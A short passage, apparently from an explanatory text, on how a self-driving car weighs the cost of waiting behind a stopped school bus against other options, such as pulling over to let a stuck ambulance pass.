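The penalties change with the situation. A broken-down school bus may stay for an hour, so the car eventually needs another way to resolve the uncertainty. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, the penalty for each minute of waiting could be far greater than 1. The car may then have a better option than passing the bus or staying put. For example, it could pull over to its own side of the road to let the ambulance by.
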